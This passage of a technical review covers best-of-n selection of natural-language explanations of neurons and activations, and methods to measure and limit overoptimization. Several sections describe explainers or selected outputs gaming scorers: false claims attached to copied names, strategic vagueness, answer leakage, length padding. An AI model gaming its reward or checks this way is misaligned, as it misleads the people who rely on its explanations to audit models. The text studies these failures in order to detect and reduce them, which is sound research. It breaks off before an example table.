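The share of details that passed the check more than tripled, but reconstruction barely changed. Explanations can therefore differ greatly in accuracy and still have almost the same FVE. Ten language-model judges, which did not use the string-matching rule, preferred the new explanations 83.6 percent of the time. When they compared explanations from before and after ordinary reconstruction training, they preferred the later ones only 54.5 percent of the time, which was within the margin of error of 50 percent.

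The result comes from a single model, and more than half of the details still failed the check. The check looks only for exact matches, so an explainer could learn through training to pass it without being accurate. It could copy a few names from the passage and attach false statements to them. For example, "Jake paid Anna" passes even if Anna paid Jake. The explainer could also leave out any detail it might get wrong, because the term measures the share of details that are correct, not the number.

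Exact matching can also penalize a correct explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations mentioned Russian while an early version of Opus 4.6 was processing an English prompt, before the text gave any clear reason to. The model then answered in Russian, and the researchers used the explanations to find faulty training data. A reward for words found in the prompt would have discouraged the explainer from mentioning Russian.

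A language-model judge can recognize paraphrases and check whole claims, but it can also reward vague explanations. When *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations contained fewer of them but became vague, because an explanation with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The ordinary explainer wrongly described one passage as promoting a Korean club at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty called it an announcement involving "Korean language or cultural participation", likely in a university setting.

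Applying the judge only during the final 50 iterations worked better. Claims about the passage became substantially more accurate, while average vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The main drawback was that explanations became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. This is a reason for caution, because a judge that checks claims against the text does not reward reporting something present only in the activations.

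### Choosing among finished explanations

No published experiment seems to have sampled n explanations of the same activation, kept the one with the best reconstruction, and measured how its accuracy changed with n. Three experiments come close, but any claim about how best-of-n selection affects accuracy is still an inference.

Denamganaï used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several alternatives that each changed one or two claims. Some methods ranked the accounts using the reconstructor, and others used a language-model judge. One of the reconstructor methods compared each account with the activation itself, which is close to best-of-n by reconstruction with prepared candidates. In the table, 0 percent is the result with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100 percent is a perfect ranking.

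| How the accounts were ranked | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor, true account in its original wording | About 18% | At most 28% |
| Reconstructor, true account paraphrased | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Judge with the NLA explanation | 12% | About 25% |

A judge that saw the full conversation scored 92 to 100 percent, so the accounts were easy to tell apart with the right evidence. The reconstructor was much better at matching an account to the right conversation, a task on which methods using the activation or the explanation scored 58 to 74 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Reconstruction can therefore identify the right subject but barely separates a true account from a similar false one. It might do somewhat better on candidates from the NLA's own explainer, because the reconstructor was trained on texts of that kind, not these accounts.

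Dingeto tested how well a false statement can score when someone searches for the best-scoring one. The experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open model that Dingeto had trained further to keep information about 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. Replacing a correct word in an explanation with a random false one from this list lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173. Trying every false word on the list and keeping the highest-scoring one lowered it by only 0.022, so the search removed 87 percent of the penalty. An explainer doesn't search for false statements this way, but a larger pool of candidate explanations is also more likely to contain an error that barely lowers the score.

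In the third experiment, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with a language model that selected the best of five explanations by judging their truth. According to a separate judge, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent. Dingeto concludes that accurate explanations are too rare among the samples for selection to find them. In the published Qwen2.5-7B NLA, a linear probe could recover few specific facts from the activations. If a detail is missing from the activation, the explainer can only guess it, and more samples produce more guesses. Explanations sampled for larger models may be more accurate, since about a quarter of the specific details for Opus 4.6 were correct.

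These results suggest that choosing the best of a few explanations by reconstruction would mostly discard those about the wrong subject, and would do little to distinguish between explanations that have the right subject but differ in their details. Increasing the number of explanations, n, should keep raising the winning score, partly through names and quotations that identify the activation more precisely, whether or not they are true. The decline seen during training is less likely at a small n, because best-of-n selection changes neither the explainer nor the reconstructor.

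Recurrence is a better sign that a particular claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims which also appeared at earlier tokens were more likely to be correct. Best-of-n at a single token discards this evidence, since it keeps one explanation and doesn't use what the others have in common.

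## Measuring the gap in a selection pipeline

Published work on neuron and activation descriptions lacks a curve of fidelity against n, but anyone who runs a selection pipeline can measure one. It takes one large pool of candidates per item, where an item is a neuron, feature, activation or answer that needs an explanation. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the items, the largest n of interest and the fidelity check, and write these choices down before looking at any winners.
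2. Split the text into three parts, one for writing explanations, one for scoring them and one for checking them.
3. Sample N candidates for each item in the same way as the pipeline does, with N at least as large as the largest n.
4. Score every candidate once with the pipeline's own scorer.
5. Run the fidelity check on the candidates, using only the third part of the text.
6. Calculate the winner's expected score and fidelity for every n up to N.

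### Fixing the check and splitting the text

Someone who has already read the selected explanations can usually find a check that those explanations pass. Running three noisy checks and reporting only the most favorable result overstates fidelity, just as picking the highest of three noisy scores does.

The check itself needs testing on cases with a known answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this for benchmarks of sparse autoencoders. It includes 35 ordinary autoencoders trained on synthetic data, three deliberately damaged ones, and a perfect one built from the true features. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last. A simple equivalent for explanations is to swap them between neurons. If the swapped explanations do nearly as well as the originals, the check cannot detect subtler errors. The false-positive test that Oikarinen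 and colleagues applied to scoring measures also works here, because it exposes a check that fails to penalize overly broad explanations.

Passages withheld from the explainer can still give a biased score if they were used to select explanations. In *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), one language model named features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second model, given only the name, had to pick out the held-out passages on which the feature was active. Shen kept a name if the second model's choices had a Matthews correlation (a correlation between two yes-or-no variables) of at least 0.7 with the feature's activity. Only 1,772 of 11,082 names passed. Because these held-out passages were used to select the 1,772 names, an unbiased score for those names requires a third set of passages.

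Splitting by document is safer than splitting by excerpt. Two excerpts from one contract share names and phrases, so an explanation that overfits to the first may also do well on the second.

### Every n from one pool

The direct way to measure best-of-16 is to sample 16 candidates, keep the highest-scoring one, check it, and repeat many times. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a much more efficient method that reuses one pool of candidates for every n.

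Sort the N candidates by score, lowest first, and imagine drawing n of them at random. There are C(N, n) possible subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Candidate i wins if the draw includes it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets. Its chance of winning is therefore

wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

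and the winner's expected fidelity is the sum of wᵢ·fᵢ, where fᵢ is the fidelity of candidate i. The same weights applied to the scores give the winner's expected score. In code, it is easiest to start from the top candidate, whose weight is n/N, and work down with wᵢ₋₁ = wᵢ·(i − n)/(i − 1).

The table works through an invented pool of four, with score and fidelity already on one scale.

| Candidate | Score | Fidelity | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
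|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Winner's expected score | | | 0.525 | 0.717 | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Winner's expected fidelity | | | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.475 | 0.400 |
| Gap | | | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.500 |

For n = 2, the expected fidelity is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4)/6 = 0.517. Fidelity peaks at n = 2 and then falls, while the score and the gap keep rising. A single item's curve mostly reflects chance, so the useful curve is the average over many items.

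The estimate is unbiased if the candidates are independent samples from one explainer, because a random subset of n then has the same distribution as n fresh samples. The estimate does not apply to a pipeline such as NeuronScope, which writes each new candidate in response to earlier scores and so has to be run separately at each n. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) point out a less obvious exception, a pool of four outputs from one generator and four from another. Random subsets contain varying mixtures of the two, so they do not reproduce samples from either generator.

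A detection score based on 20 texts can take only 21 values, so a pool of 64 candidates must contain ties. Even reward-model scores tie if the software rounds them. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), scores were stored at low precision, and only 6 to 40 percent of the scores in a prompt's pool were distinct, depending on the configuration. An ordinary sort would then favor whichever tied candidate came first or last in the file. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which uses the same estimator for generated images, avoids this by giving every member of a tied group the group's average result. If candidates 3 and 4 above had tied, the estimate at n = 4 would be 0.55, instead of 0.4 or 0.7 depending on the file order.

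A resource-intensive fidelity check does not need to cover the whole pool. With N = 64, the ten highest-scoring candidates account for 96 percent of the weight at n = 16, but only 50 percent at n = 4. The estimate also becomes noisier as n approaches N, because it depends on very few candidates. At n = N/4 it is about as precise as an average of seven independent candidates per item, and at n = N it uses only one.

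### Putting score and fidelity on one scale

Subtracting a correlation of 0.60 from a detection accuracy of 0.85 doesn't give a meaningful gap, because the two measures use different scales. The simplest solution is to use the same measure for both, such as correlation on the scoring text and on fresh text. If the measures differ, both can be rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. Guessing on a balanced detection test gives an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70.

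Another option is to express both the scorer's score and fidelity in standard deviations of the unselected candidates for the same item, as the theoretical curves do. The gap at n = 1 is then zero by construction, and its growth with n reflects selection alone. This works badly when candidates hardly differ in fidelity, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes noise look like a large effect.

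Ranks have no units. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* gives the candidate ranked k-th from the bottom of a pool of N a value of k/(N + 1). Without ties, the expected score rank of the winner among n candidates is n/(n + 1) for any scorer, so only the fidelity rank needs measuring. In the pool of four, the score ranks for n = 1 to 4 are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80, and the fidelity ranks are 0.50, 0.57, 0.50 and 0.40. However, ranks ignore the size of differences. A fidelity drop of 0.01 can lower the rank as much as a drop of 0.5, so it is best to plot fidelity in its original units as well.

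### Error bars

Candidates for one item share the item's difficulty, its scoring excerpts and the explainer's tendencies, so they are not independent evidence about the average. Shah and Li therefore calculate one estimate per item and treat the items as the sample. If the estimates for T items have standard deviation s, the 95 percent interval is their mean plus or minus 1.96·s/√T. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole items, each with all its candidates.

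Suppose there are 200 items with 64 candidates each, and fidelity varies with a standard deviation of 0.25 between items. The standard error of the mean fidelity is 0.25/√200, or 0.018. Treating all 12,800 candidates as independent would give 0.002, which is eight times too small and would make random variation in the curve look like a real effect.

A good way to compare two values of n is to take the difference in fidelity for each item and then average. Fidelity varies far more between items than it does for one item between n = 4 and n = 16, and the subtraction removes the variation between items. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, 200 items give a standard error of 0.007, small enough to detect a change of about 0.015.

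### What the available checks cost and miss

| Fidelity check | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh activations | Running the explained model on new text, plus a model to apply the explanation | Tests what activates the component, not what it does |
| Interventions | Running the explained model with the component changed | Noisy, and other components may compensate |
| Components with known functions | Building the set once | Real components are messier |
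| Human raters | A few dollars per explanation | Rater error and lack of expertise |

The usual starting point is to test explanations on fresh activations from the explained model, because these are the correct answers against which predictions can be checked. The main weakness is the model that predicts activations from an explanation, since it may misread the explanation in the same way the scorer did.

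Interventions, such as Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring or Huang and colleagues' intervention mode, test whether changing a component has the effect an explanation implies. A null result can be hard to interpret because changing one neuron may have no measurable effect even if the explanation is right. The test therefore needs a random component and one with a known effect for comparison.

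*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides components with known functions, in the form of more than 2,000 small programs that an explainer can query but not read. About half work on numbers and most of the others on strings. The programs closest to neurons are 140 functions that rate how strongly a word relates to a hidden concept. If the concept is plants and botany, "garden" and "tree" should get high values and "car" a low one. The language model Vicuna-13B computes the ratings, which averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words. Another 60 functions respond to either of two concepts, like a neuron with several meanings. Other programs have a built-in exception, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

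FIND suits a selection experiment because it provides the true rule for each function. One can run the pipeline on the 60 two-concept functions and count, at each n, how many of the selected descriptions name both concepts. If the score rises with n but that count doesn't, the scorer is rewarding something other than naming both concepts.

Schwettmann and colleagues' test for descriptions is more lenient. A language model receives the description and three input-output pairs, and has to choose the pair that came from the function. The description "returns a country's capital" would usually pass despite missing the exception for Asian countries, because the error shows only if the function's pair involves one of them. It is better to test the winning descriptions on inputs where the exception applies. In 2023 the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately, typically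 because it captured the overall behavior but missed such local details.

An expert's published explanation of a real component is a weaker reference than a known function. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system's explanations of model circuits with human-written ones. The system looked competitive, but closer examination showed problems in the evaluation that the apparent agreement had hidden.

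### Human ratings for about two dollars

Crowdsourced studies of explanations have mostly asked people whether a description fits a neuron's strongest activations, so they miss descriptions that are too broad. Measuring the correlation between description and activations over a whole data set catches these, but every input needs a label. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that labeling 50,000 images to evaluate one explanation of one neuron in an image model would cost about $600. By sampling images and combining ratings more efficiently, they evaluated 1,000 explanations for $2,160. Uniform sampling with a majority vote would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

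The larger saving, about 13-fold, came from choosing which images to label. Most images neither contain the concept nor produce a strong activation, so they add little information about the correlation. The researchers used SigLIP, an image-text model that takes little compute to run, to estimate where the concept was present. They sampled images more often when this estimate and the activation together made a large contribution to the correlation. They also included some uniform sampling in case SigLIP was wrong, and gave each image less weight the more they had oversampled it, which keeps the correlation estimate unbiased.

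A further threefold saving came from the treatment of rater errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were wrong on about 23 percent of labels. With three raters, a majority vote would then wrongly mark a concept as present in 13 percent of the images without it, which swamps any rare concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the concept is present. If it appears in 5 percent of images and two of three raters report it, the probability is

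(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15.

A majority vote would have counted this image as a clear yes. Even when all three raters agree, the probability is only 0.66.

The final design used 180 images and three raters for each explanation, which cost $2.16 per explanation at $0.004 a rating. The expected error in each correlation was still 20 to 25 percent, according to the paper's supplement. That is acceptable for an average over 100 neurons but too large to distinguish two similar explanations of one neuron. Text would cost more, around $20 per explanation if an excerpt takes ten times as long to judge as an image.

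SigLIP's estimate for each image can also replace the 5 percent starting probability. This hybrid was the most accurate between roughly 100 and 1,000 ratings per explanation. With fewer ratings, SigLIP alone did as well, and with more, human ratings alone did best. But the hybrid is a poor fidelity check if SigLIP also helped to produce or select the explanations. In the study, the winning method, Linear Explanations, had learned from SigLIP's labels. When only human ratings counted, it averaged 0.10 for neurons in a vision transformer, not significantly different from the 0.09 for CLIP-Dissect, a competing method. With SigLIP's estimates included, the averages were 0.25 and 0.16. Less noise should raise every method's score, but a bias towards SigLIP's judgments, shared by Linear Explanations and the hybrid, could also have widened the lead.

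The raters were not experts, so the results may favor simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. Their labels also concern only the inputs, not a neuron's effect on the output.

### Telling the three failures apart

If fidelity lags behind the score, three further measurements on the same pool help distinguish overfitting, scorer error and a wrong target. Each keeps the original ranking and weights and replaces only fᵢ.

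Three tests can help measure the gap. The first uses the same scorer on fresh examples, which exposes overfitting. The second uses a different scorer on fresh examples, which exposes errors that the two scorers do not share. It should not reuse the original scoring excerpts, because an explanation that overfits to them could then do well with both scorers. The third is an intervention, which tests whether the score measured the right behavior. For written reasoning, counterfactual prompts can replace the intervention.

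The invented figures below show the pattern to expect when each failure occurs alone. Each figure is the increase in the winner's average from n = 1 to n = 64, in standard deviations of unselected candidates.

| Measurement | Overfitting | Scorer error | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Same scorer, fresh examples | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Second scorer, fresh examples | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
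| Intervention | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first large drop down a column indicates the cause. Real pipelines will have some of each problem, and the size of each drop indicates which to address first. The comparison has to be between increases in scores, not the scores themselves, because a second scorer may be stricter with every explanation.

A noisy measurement also shrinks the increase. You can account for this by repeating the measurement on separate data and correlating the two sets of results among candidates for the same item. If the correlation is 0.5, the measurement can show at most √0.5, or 71 percent, of the true gain. But noise can't make the average fall as n grows, so a fall larger than the error bars means the scorer is selecting candidates that are worse by that measure.

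Shah and Li measure overfitting when there is no spare text. They divide the scoring excerpts into three batches, select an explanation using two, and score the winner on the third, rotating so that each batch is held out once. Luck on the held-out batch can't influence the selection, so it doesn't inflate the winner's score. The result describes a selector that uses only two-thirds of the excerpts, which is slightly weaker than the real one. They prove that, without further assumptions about the scores, no calculation from the existing scores alone can give an unbiased result for the full selector. Adding one fresh score for the winner makes an unbiased result possible.

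### Scorers that share errors

The second scorer is the least reliable of these measurements. The WebGPT researchers trained a validation reward model on a separate split of the data and used it to judge the answers the first model had selected. This second model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected it to become too optimistic at a large enough n. Separate data removes errors due to chance in the training sample, but two models of the same kind may still both reward, say, a confident tone.

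Scorers built on different models can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language-model judges were wrong on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

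*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The causes it lists are that models learn from much of the same text, go through similar post-training and often receive similar grading prompts. Avoiding a shared provider is still sensible, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some judges significantly overrate models from their own provider, but it is not enough to make judges' errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge.

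For neuron descriptions, the error that scorers are most likely to share is misreading a description in the same way. Two simulators might both take "legal clauses" to cover any formal prose, and then both would score the description highly for a neuron that responds to formal prose in general. A small set of explanations with known quality can show how serious the problem is. If each scorer wrongly approves 20 percent of the bad explanations and their errors are independent, both will approve the same bad explanation 4 percent of the time. If both approve 12 percent, the second scorer is approving 60 percent of the bad explanations that the first one approved, so it adds little as a check. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a group of evaluators cannot, by itself, reduce an error that they all share.

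### Reading the winners

Numbers alone may not show what a scorer has begun to reward, so it is useful to read the winning explanations too. For each of 50 items, a reader can compare the winner at n = 64 with the winner of a random subset of four from the same pool, without knowing which is which. The reader should decide in advance what to look for, since any two sets of texts differ in some way. If the n = 64 winner is broader in 35 of the 50 pairs, for example, chance is an unlikely explanation (p is about 0.007).

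The subset estimator also works for any property of the text. For example, replacing fᵢ with the word count gives the winner's expected length at every n.

Growing length is the easiest to measure but isn't necessarily a fault, because a neuron with several meanings needs a longer description. In the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, Linear Explanations for one image model had an automated score of 0.24 when limited to a single concept and 0.38 with about five. To test whether the scorer rewards length itself, one can pad the small-n winners with phrases that add no information and score them again. If the padded text scores higher, the scorer is in error. If the large-n winners keep the same fidelity when shortened to the length of the small-n ones, the extra words were not informative.

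Broader explanations often name a general category instead of a specific trigger, or use qualifiers such as "various" and "related terms". Collecting near misses tests whether selection favors such explanations. These are texts that fit the explanation but may not activate the component, like "bus stop" for the "don't stop" neuron. If precision is lower at n = 64 than at n = 4, and recall is unchanged or higher, selection favors breadth.

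One way to measure unsupported details is to check each name, number and quotation against the excerpts or passage, then compare the share of false claims at small and large n. The number of false claims per explanation would be misleading, because longer explanations contain more claims. Replacing a false detail with a different false one shows whether the original detail helped the explanation win. A higher share of false claims at every n, including n = 1, suggests that they come from the explainer. *building better activation oracles*, a post about models that answer questions on activations, argues that a common training set requires information that is often hard to retrieve from the activation, and so may teach these models to guess or be vague.

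To measure answer leakage in written explanations, an evaluator can compare the share that leak at n = 4 and n = 64, using Hase and colleagues' test of hiding the question from the simulator. In a neuron description, the equivalent of a leaked answer is a quoted word that happens to appear in the scoring excerpts. The evaluator can remove the excerpts that contain the word and rescore both winners. If the large-n winner's score falls much more than the small-n winner's, the next step is to check fresh activating text, where the word will be common if it is a genuine trigger and rare if it was specific to the scoring sample.

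## Choosing n, the selection rule and repairs to the scorer

The simplest way to limit overoptimization is to sample fewer candidates. It requires no new scorer or selection rule, only fidelity checks on some calibration items. A more elaborate method should have to beat best-of-n at its best n, since almost any method looks good compared with best-of-n when n is far too large.

### Picking n on some items and confirming it on others

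The calibration items should be a random sample of the items that need explaining. The natural choice is the n with the highest measured fidelity on them, but that measured fidelity is too high, as a winning score is, because picking the highest estimate favors estimates that err upward. If seven values of n were equally good and their estimates had independent standard errors of 0.02, the best of the seven would look 0.027 better than it is, on average. Estimates from one pool share much of their error, so the real bias is usually smaller, but measuring it requires new items. It is therefore best to fix n, run the pipeline on items not used to choose it, and report the fidelity measured there, with n = 1 for comparison.

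When the curve is flat near its peak, the smaller n is usually better. Suppose fidelity peaks at 0.610 for n = 16 and is 0.603 for n = 8, and the paired difference has a standard error of 0.006. The 95 percent interval for the loss from choosing 8 runs from −0.005 to 0.019. If a loss of 0.02 would not matter, n = 8 is the better choice because it needs half as many samples, roughly halves the chance of returning a rare explanation that games the scorer and that calibration missed, and inflates the winning scores less. The choice should depend on whether the loss could be large enough to matter, not on whether it is statistically significant. With few calibration items, no difference would be significant, and a rule based on significance would always choose n = 1.

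Khalaf and colleagues find the best n with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which solves an equation for the point where the curve is level. If Q(u) is the average fidelity at score quantile u, the equation is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u changes sign at u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.94 for n = 16. Raising n slightly above 16 moves probability from candidates below the 94th percentile of scores to candidates above it. This helps only if the candidates that gain probability are more faithful, on a weighted average, than those that lose it. The curve is level at the bottom of a dip as well as at a peak, and a curve with several peaks gives several solutions. Plotting the whole curve avoids both problems and needs no more data than HedgeTune, which also requires the true quality of every calibration candidate.

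### When to report no explanation

Best-of-n by itself always returns the highest-scoring candidate, even when every candidate is poor. A chatbot has to reply with something, but someone explaining neurons can leave an entry blank.

A minimum score is the obvious remedy, and the right minimum depends on n. Suppose some neurons have no good short description, and each candidate for them has a 2 percent chance of scoring above 0.6 by luck. The share of these neurons that get an entry above 0.6 then rises from 2 percent with one candidate per neuron to 73 percent with 64. The minimum therefore has to be set using calibration winners selected at the n that the pipeline uses. If 90 percent of winners scoring above 0.8 pass the fidelity check, but only 40 percent of those between 0.6 and 0.8 do, an auditor who needs at least 80 percent of entries to be right should publish only those scoring above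 0.8.

Checking every winning explanation on fresh text is better still when the budget allows it. For Choi and colleagues' database of neuron descriptions, this would have added only about 1 percent to the cost. An entry should stay blank if its explanation does no better on the check than one written for a different neuron. Blank entries should also be counted, because a pipeline that publishes explanations only for easy neurons will have a high average fidelity that doesn't reflect how well it explains the model as a whole.

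### Soft best-of-n

Instead of always taking the highest score, soft best-of-n chooses at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win. Candidate i, with score sᵢ, wins with probability

exp(λsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λsⱼ).

When λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely to be selected, and as λ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues first convert scores to quantiles, so that λ means the same thing for any scorer. At the best λ, the covariance between score quantile and true quality is zero among the selected outputs. If the covariance is positive, raising λ still helps, and if it is negative, λ is already too high.

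Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on summaries and chat responses, not on explanations. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scorer agree with the true reward except at the top of the range, where higher scores meant lower true reward. When the misleading range was the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with the best λ earned about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. Both rules used the same n, so the comparison doesn't show that soft best-of-n beats plain best-of-n run with a smaller n.

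Their other experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. The scorers were small reward models, some trained with a quarter of their labels wrong. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. Where plain best-of-n declined at large n, tuning either λ or n avoided the decline. When a scorer's ratings conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the scorer.

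Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random as one plus a Poisson variable. For a given average score quantile, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible. This is useful for staying close to the explainer's usual output, but it does not protect against a misleading scorer. In the experiments, the true reward under best-of-Poisson also rose and then fell.

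### Whether best-of-n is optimal

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the 2025 paper whose lower bound came up earlier, proved that best-of-n degrades at large n and can fall short of the best possible result even when n is well chosen. It proposes adding a penalty on χ² divergence, another measure of how far selection moves the output distribution. Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. Both results hold because the papers measure success differently.

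The 2025 paper assumes that the scorer's mean squared error is small, and it measures average true reward. Sriraman and Block assume that the scorer seldom puts two typical responses in the wrong order, and they measure the win rate, which is the chance that the selected response is truly better than a random one, with ties counting half. If the scorer misorders a share ε of pairs, they show that best-of-n's win rate falls short of any chosen comparison model's by at most a constant times

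n · ε · log(1/ε) + E.

The first term, the damage from scorer errors, can grow in proportion to n. The second, E, shrinks as n grows. It measures how much the comparison model relies on responses so rare that n samples would probably miss them. Sriraman and Block also prove that no rule that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a result better than the best trade-off between these terms by more than a logarithmic factor.

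Win rate ignores how badly a response loses, which matters a great deal for explanations. Suppose random candidates have fidelity spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. One rule returns an explanation with fidelity 0.60 four times in five and a worthless one otherwise. Another always returns an explanation with fidelity 0.55. Against a random candidate, the first rule has the higher win rate, 80% to 75%, even though a fifth of its explanations are worthless.

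| Rule | Win rate | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 four times in five, otherwise 0 | 80% | 0.48 |
| Always 0.55 | 75% | 0.55 |

The first rule has the higher win rate, but its average fidelity is lower than a random candidate's. An auditor who acts on each explanation should prefer the second rule, so the guarantee on win rate is not a good reason to use best-of-n for auditing. The disagreement disappears if each explanation is either acceptable or unacceptable. The win rate is then ½ + (a − b)/2, where a is the share of selected explanations that are acceptable and b is the share of all candidates that are. Since b does not depend on the selection rule, maximizing a also maximizes the win rate. According to both papers, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in this case.

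The two sides differ less in practice than the theorems suggest. Sriraman and Block note that in the 2025 paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the χ² method or needed fewer samples. According to both papers, a large n can do harm.

Sriraman and Block address that problem with a variant that samples N candidates, ranks them by score and chooses one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 64 and M = 8, it picks from the top eight. No candidate can then become more than about M times as likely as it was before selection, however large N is. The bound on the loss from scorer errors is therefore proportional to M instead of N, and sampling more candidates only improves the guarantee. When they say they prove that the variant eliminates reward hacking, they mean this guarantee, which again concerns win rate.

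In the earlier example, where 1 percent of candidates were gaming explanations with a fidelity of 0.10, best-of-8 had an expected fidelity of 0.57 and best-of-64 had 0.41. The variant, choosing at random from the top eight of 64, gives 0.59, and this doesn't change as N grows if M remains 8. Gaming explanations make up about 8 percent of the top eighth, so they are chosen about 8 percent of the time. If M is 64, they make up 64 percent of the top group and expected fidelity settles at 0.33. The variant therefore makes it safe to increase N, but M still has to be chosen on calibration items, as n was. Sriraman and Block's paper is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tried the variant on explanations.

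### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Soft and top-group selection treat all high-scoring candidates as equally suspect. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to identify the candidates whose scores are likely to be wrong. They assume that a reward model is most reliable on responses like those it usually scores, and train a second network to recognize such responses.

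The second network, called the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses sampled from the language model. It needs no labels. When a new response resembles the training responses, the predictor's error is small. When the response is unusual, the error is larger. Selection then uses

cautious score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error,

with both quantities scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one on a separate set of responses.

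Yu and colleagues tested this on answers written by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
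| Both combined | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score was 3.3 points better than the reward model even when each used its best n, so the gain does not come only from correcting for too large an n. The penalty also removed most, but not all, of the decline, although the paper's text describes the cautious curve as rising throughout.

On the two harder sets, the reward model made selection worse, and choosing the most familiar answer without using it worked best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to spurious patterns in the reward model's judgments. Some of the effect may come from formatting. For one question, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.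 A predictor trained on ordinary answers can detect a missing final line without being able to detect bad reasoning. The 1.7 percent accuracy on BigBench-Hard, which contains many multiple-choice questions, is also far below what guessing would achieve, so the grader probably could not read many of the selected answers.

Larger predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of smaller ones, but accuracy after selection was lower because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers. Using a randomly initialized network's features as the target barely helped, with at most 74.9 percent accuracy at n = 512, so the penalty depends on the features that the reward model has learned.

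Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats plain best-of-n in a simplified linear model where the scorer errs only in directions in which ordinary responses don't vary. That assumption may not hold for explanations. If the explainer often writes "technical terms" and the simulator has learned to reward it, caution won't penalize the phrase, because it is familiar. Caution could also penalize a correct explanation for being unfamiliar, as the list of "ab" fragments for neuron L31/N8883 may well be. The method needs access to the scorer's internal features, so it could work with a fine-tuned simulator but not with a model available only through an interface that returns text. Yu and colleagues tested it only on answers.

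### One pool, several rules

The invented pool below contains six explanations of the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Fidelity is the correlation with activations on ordinary text. Score and unfamiliarity are in standard deviations, and higher unfamiliarity means a larger prediction error.

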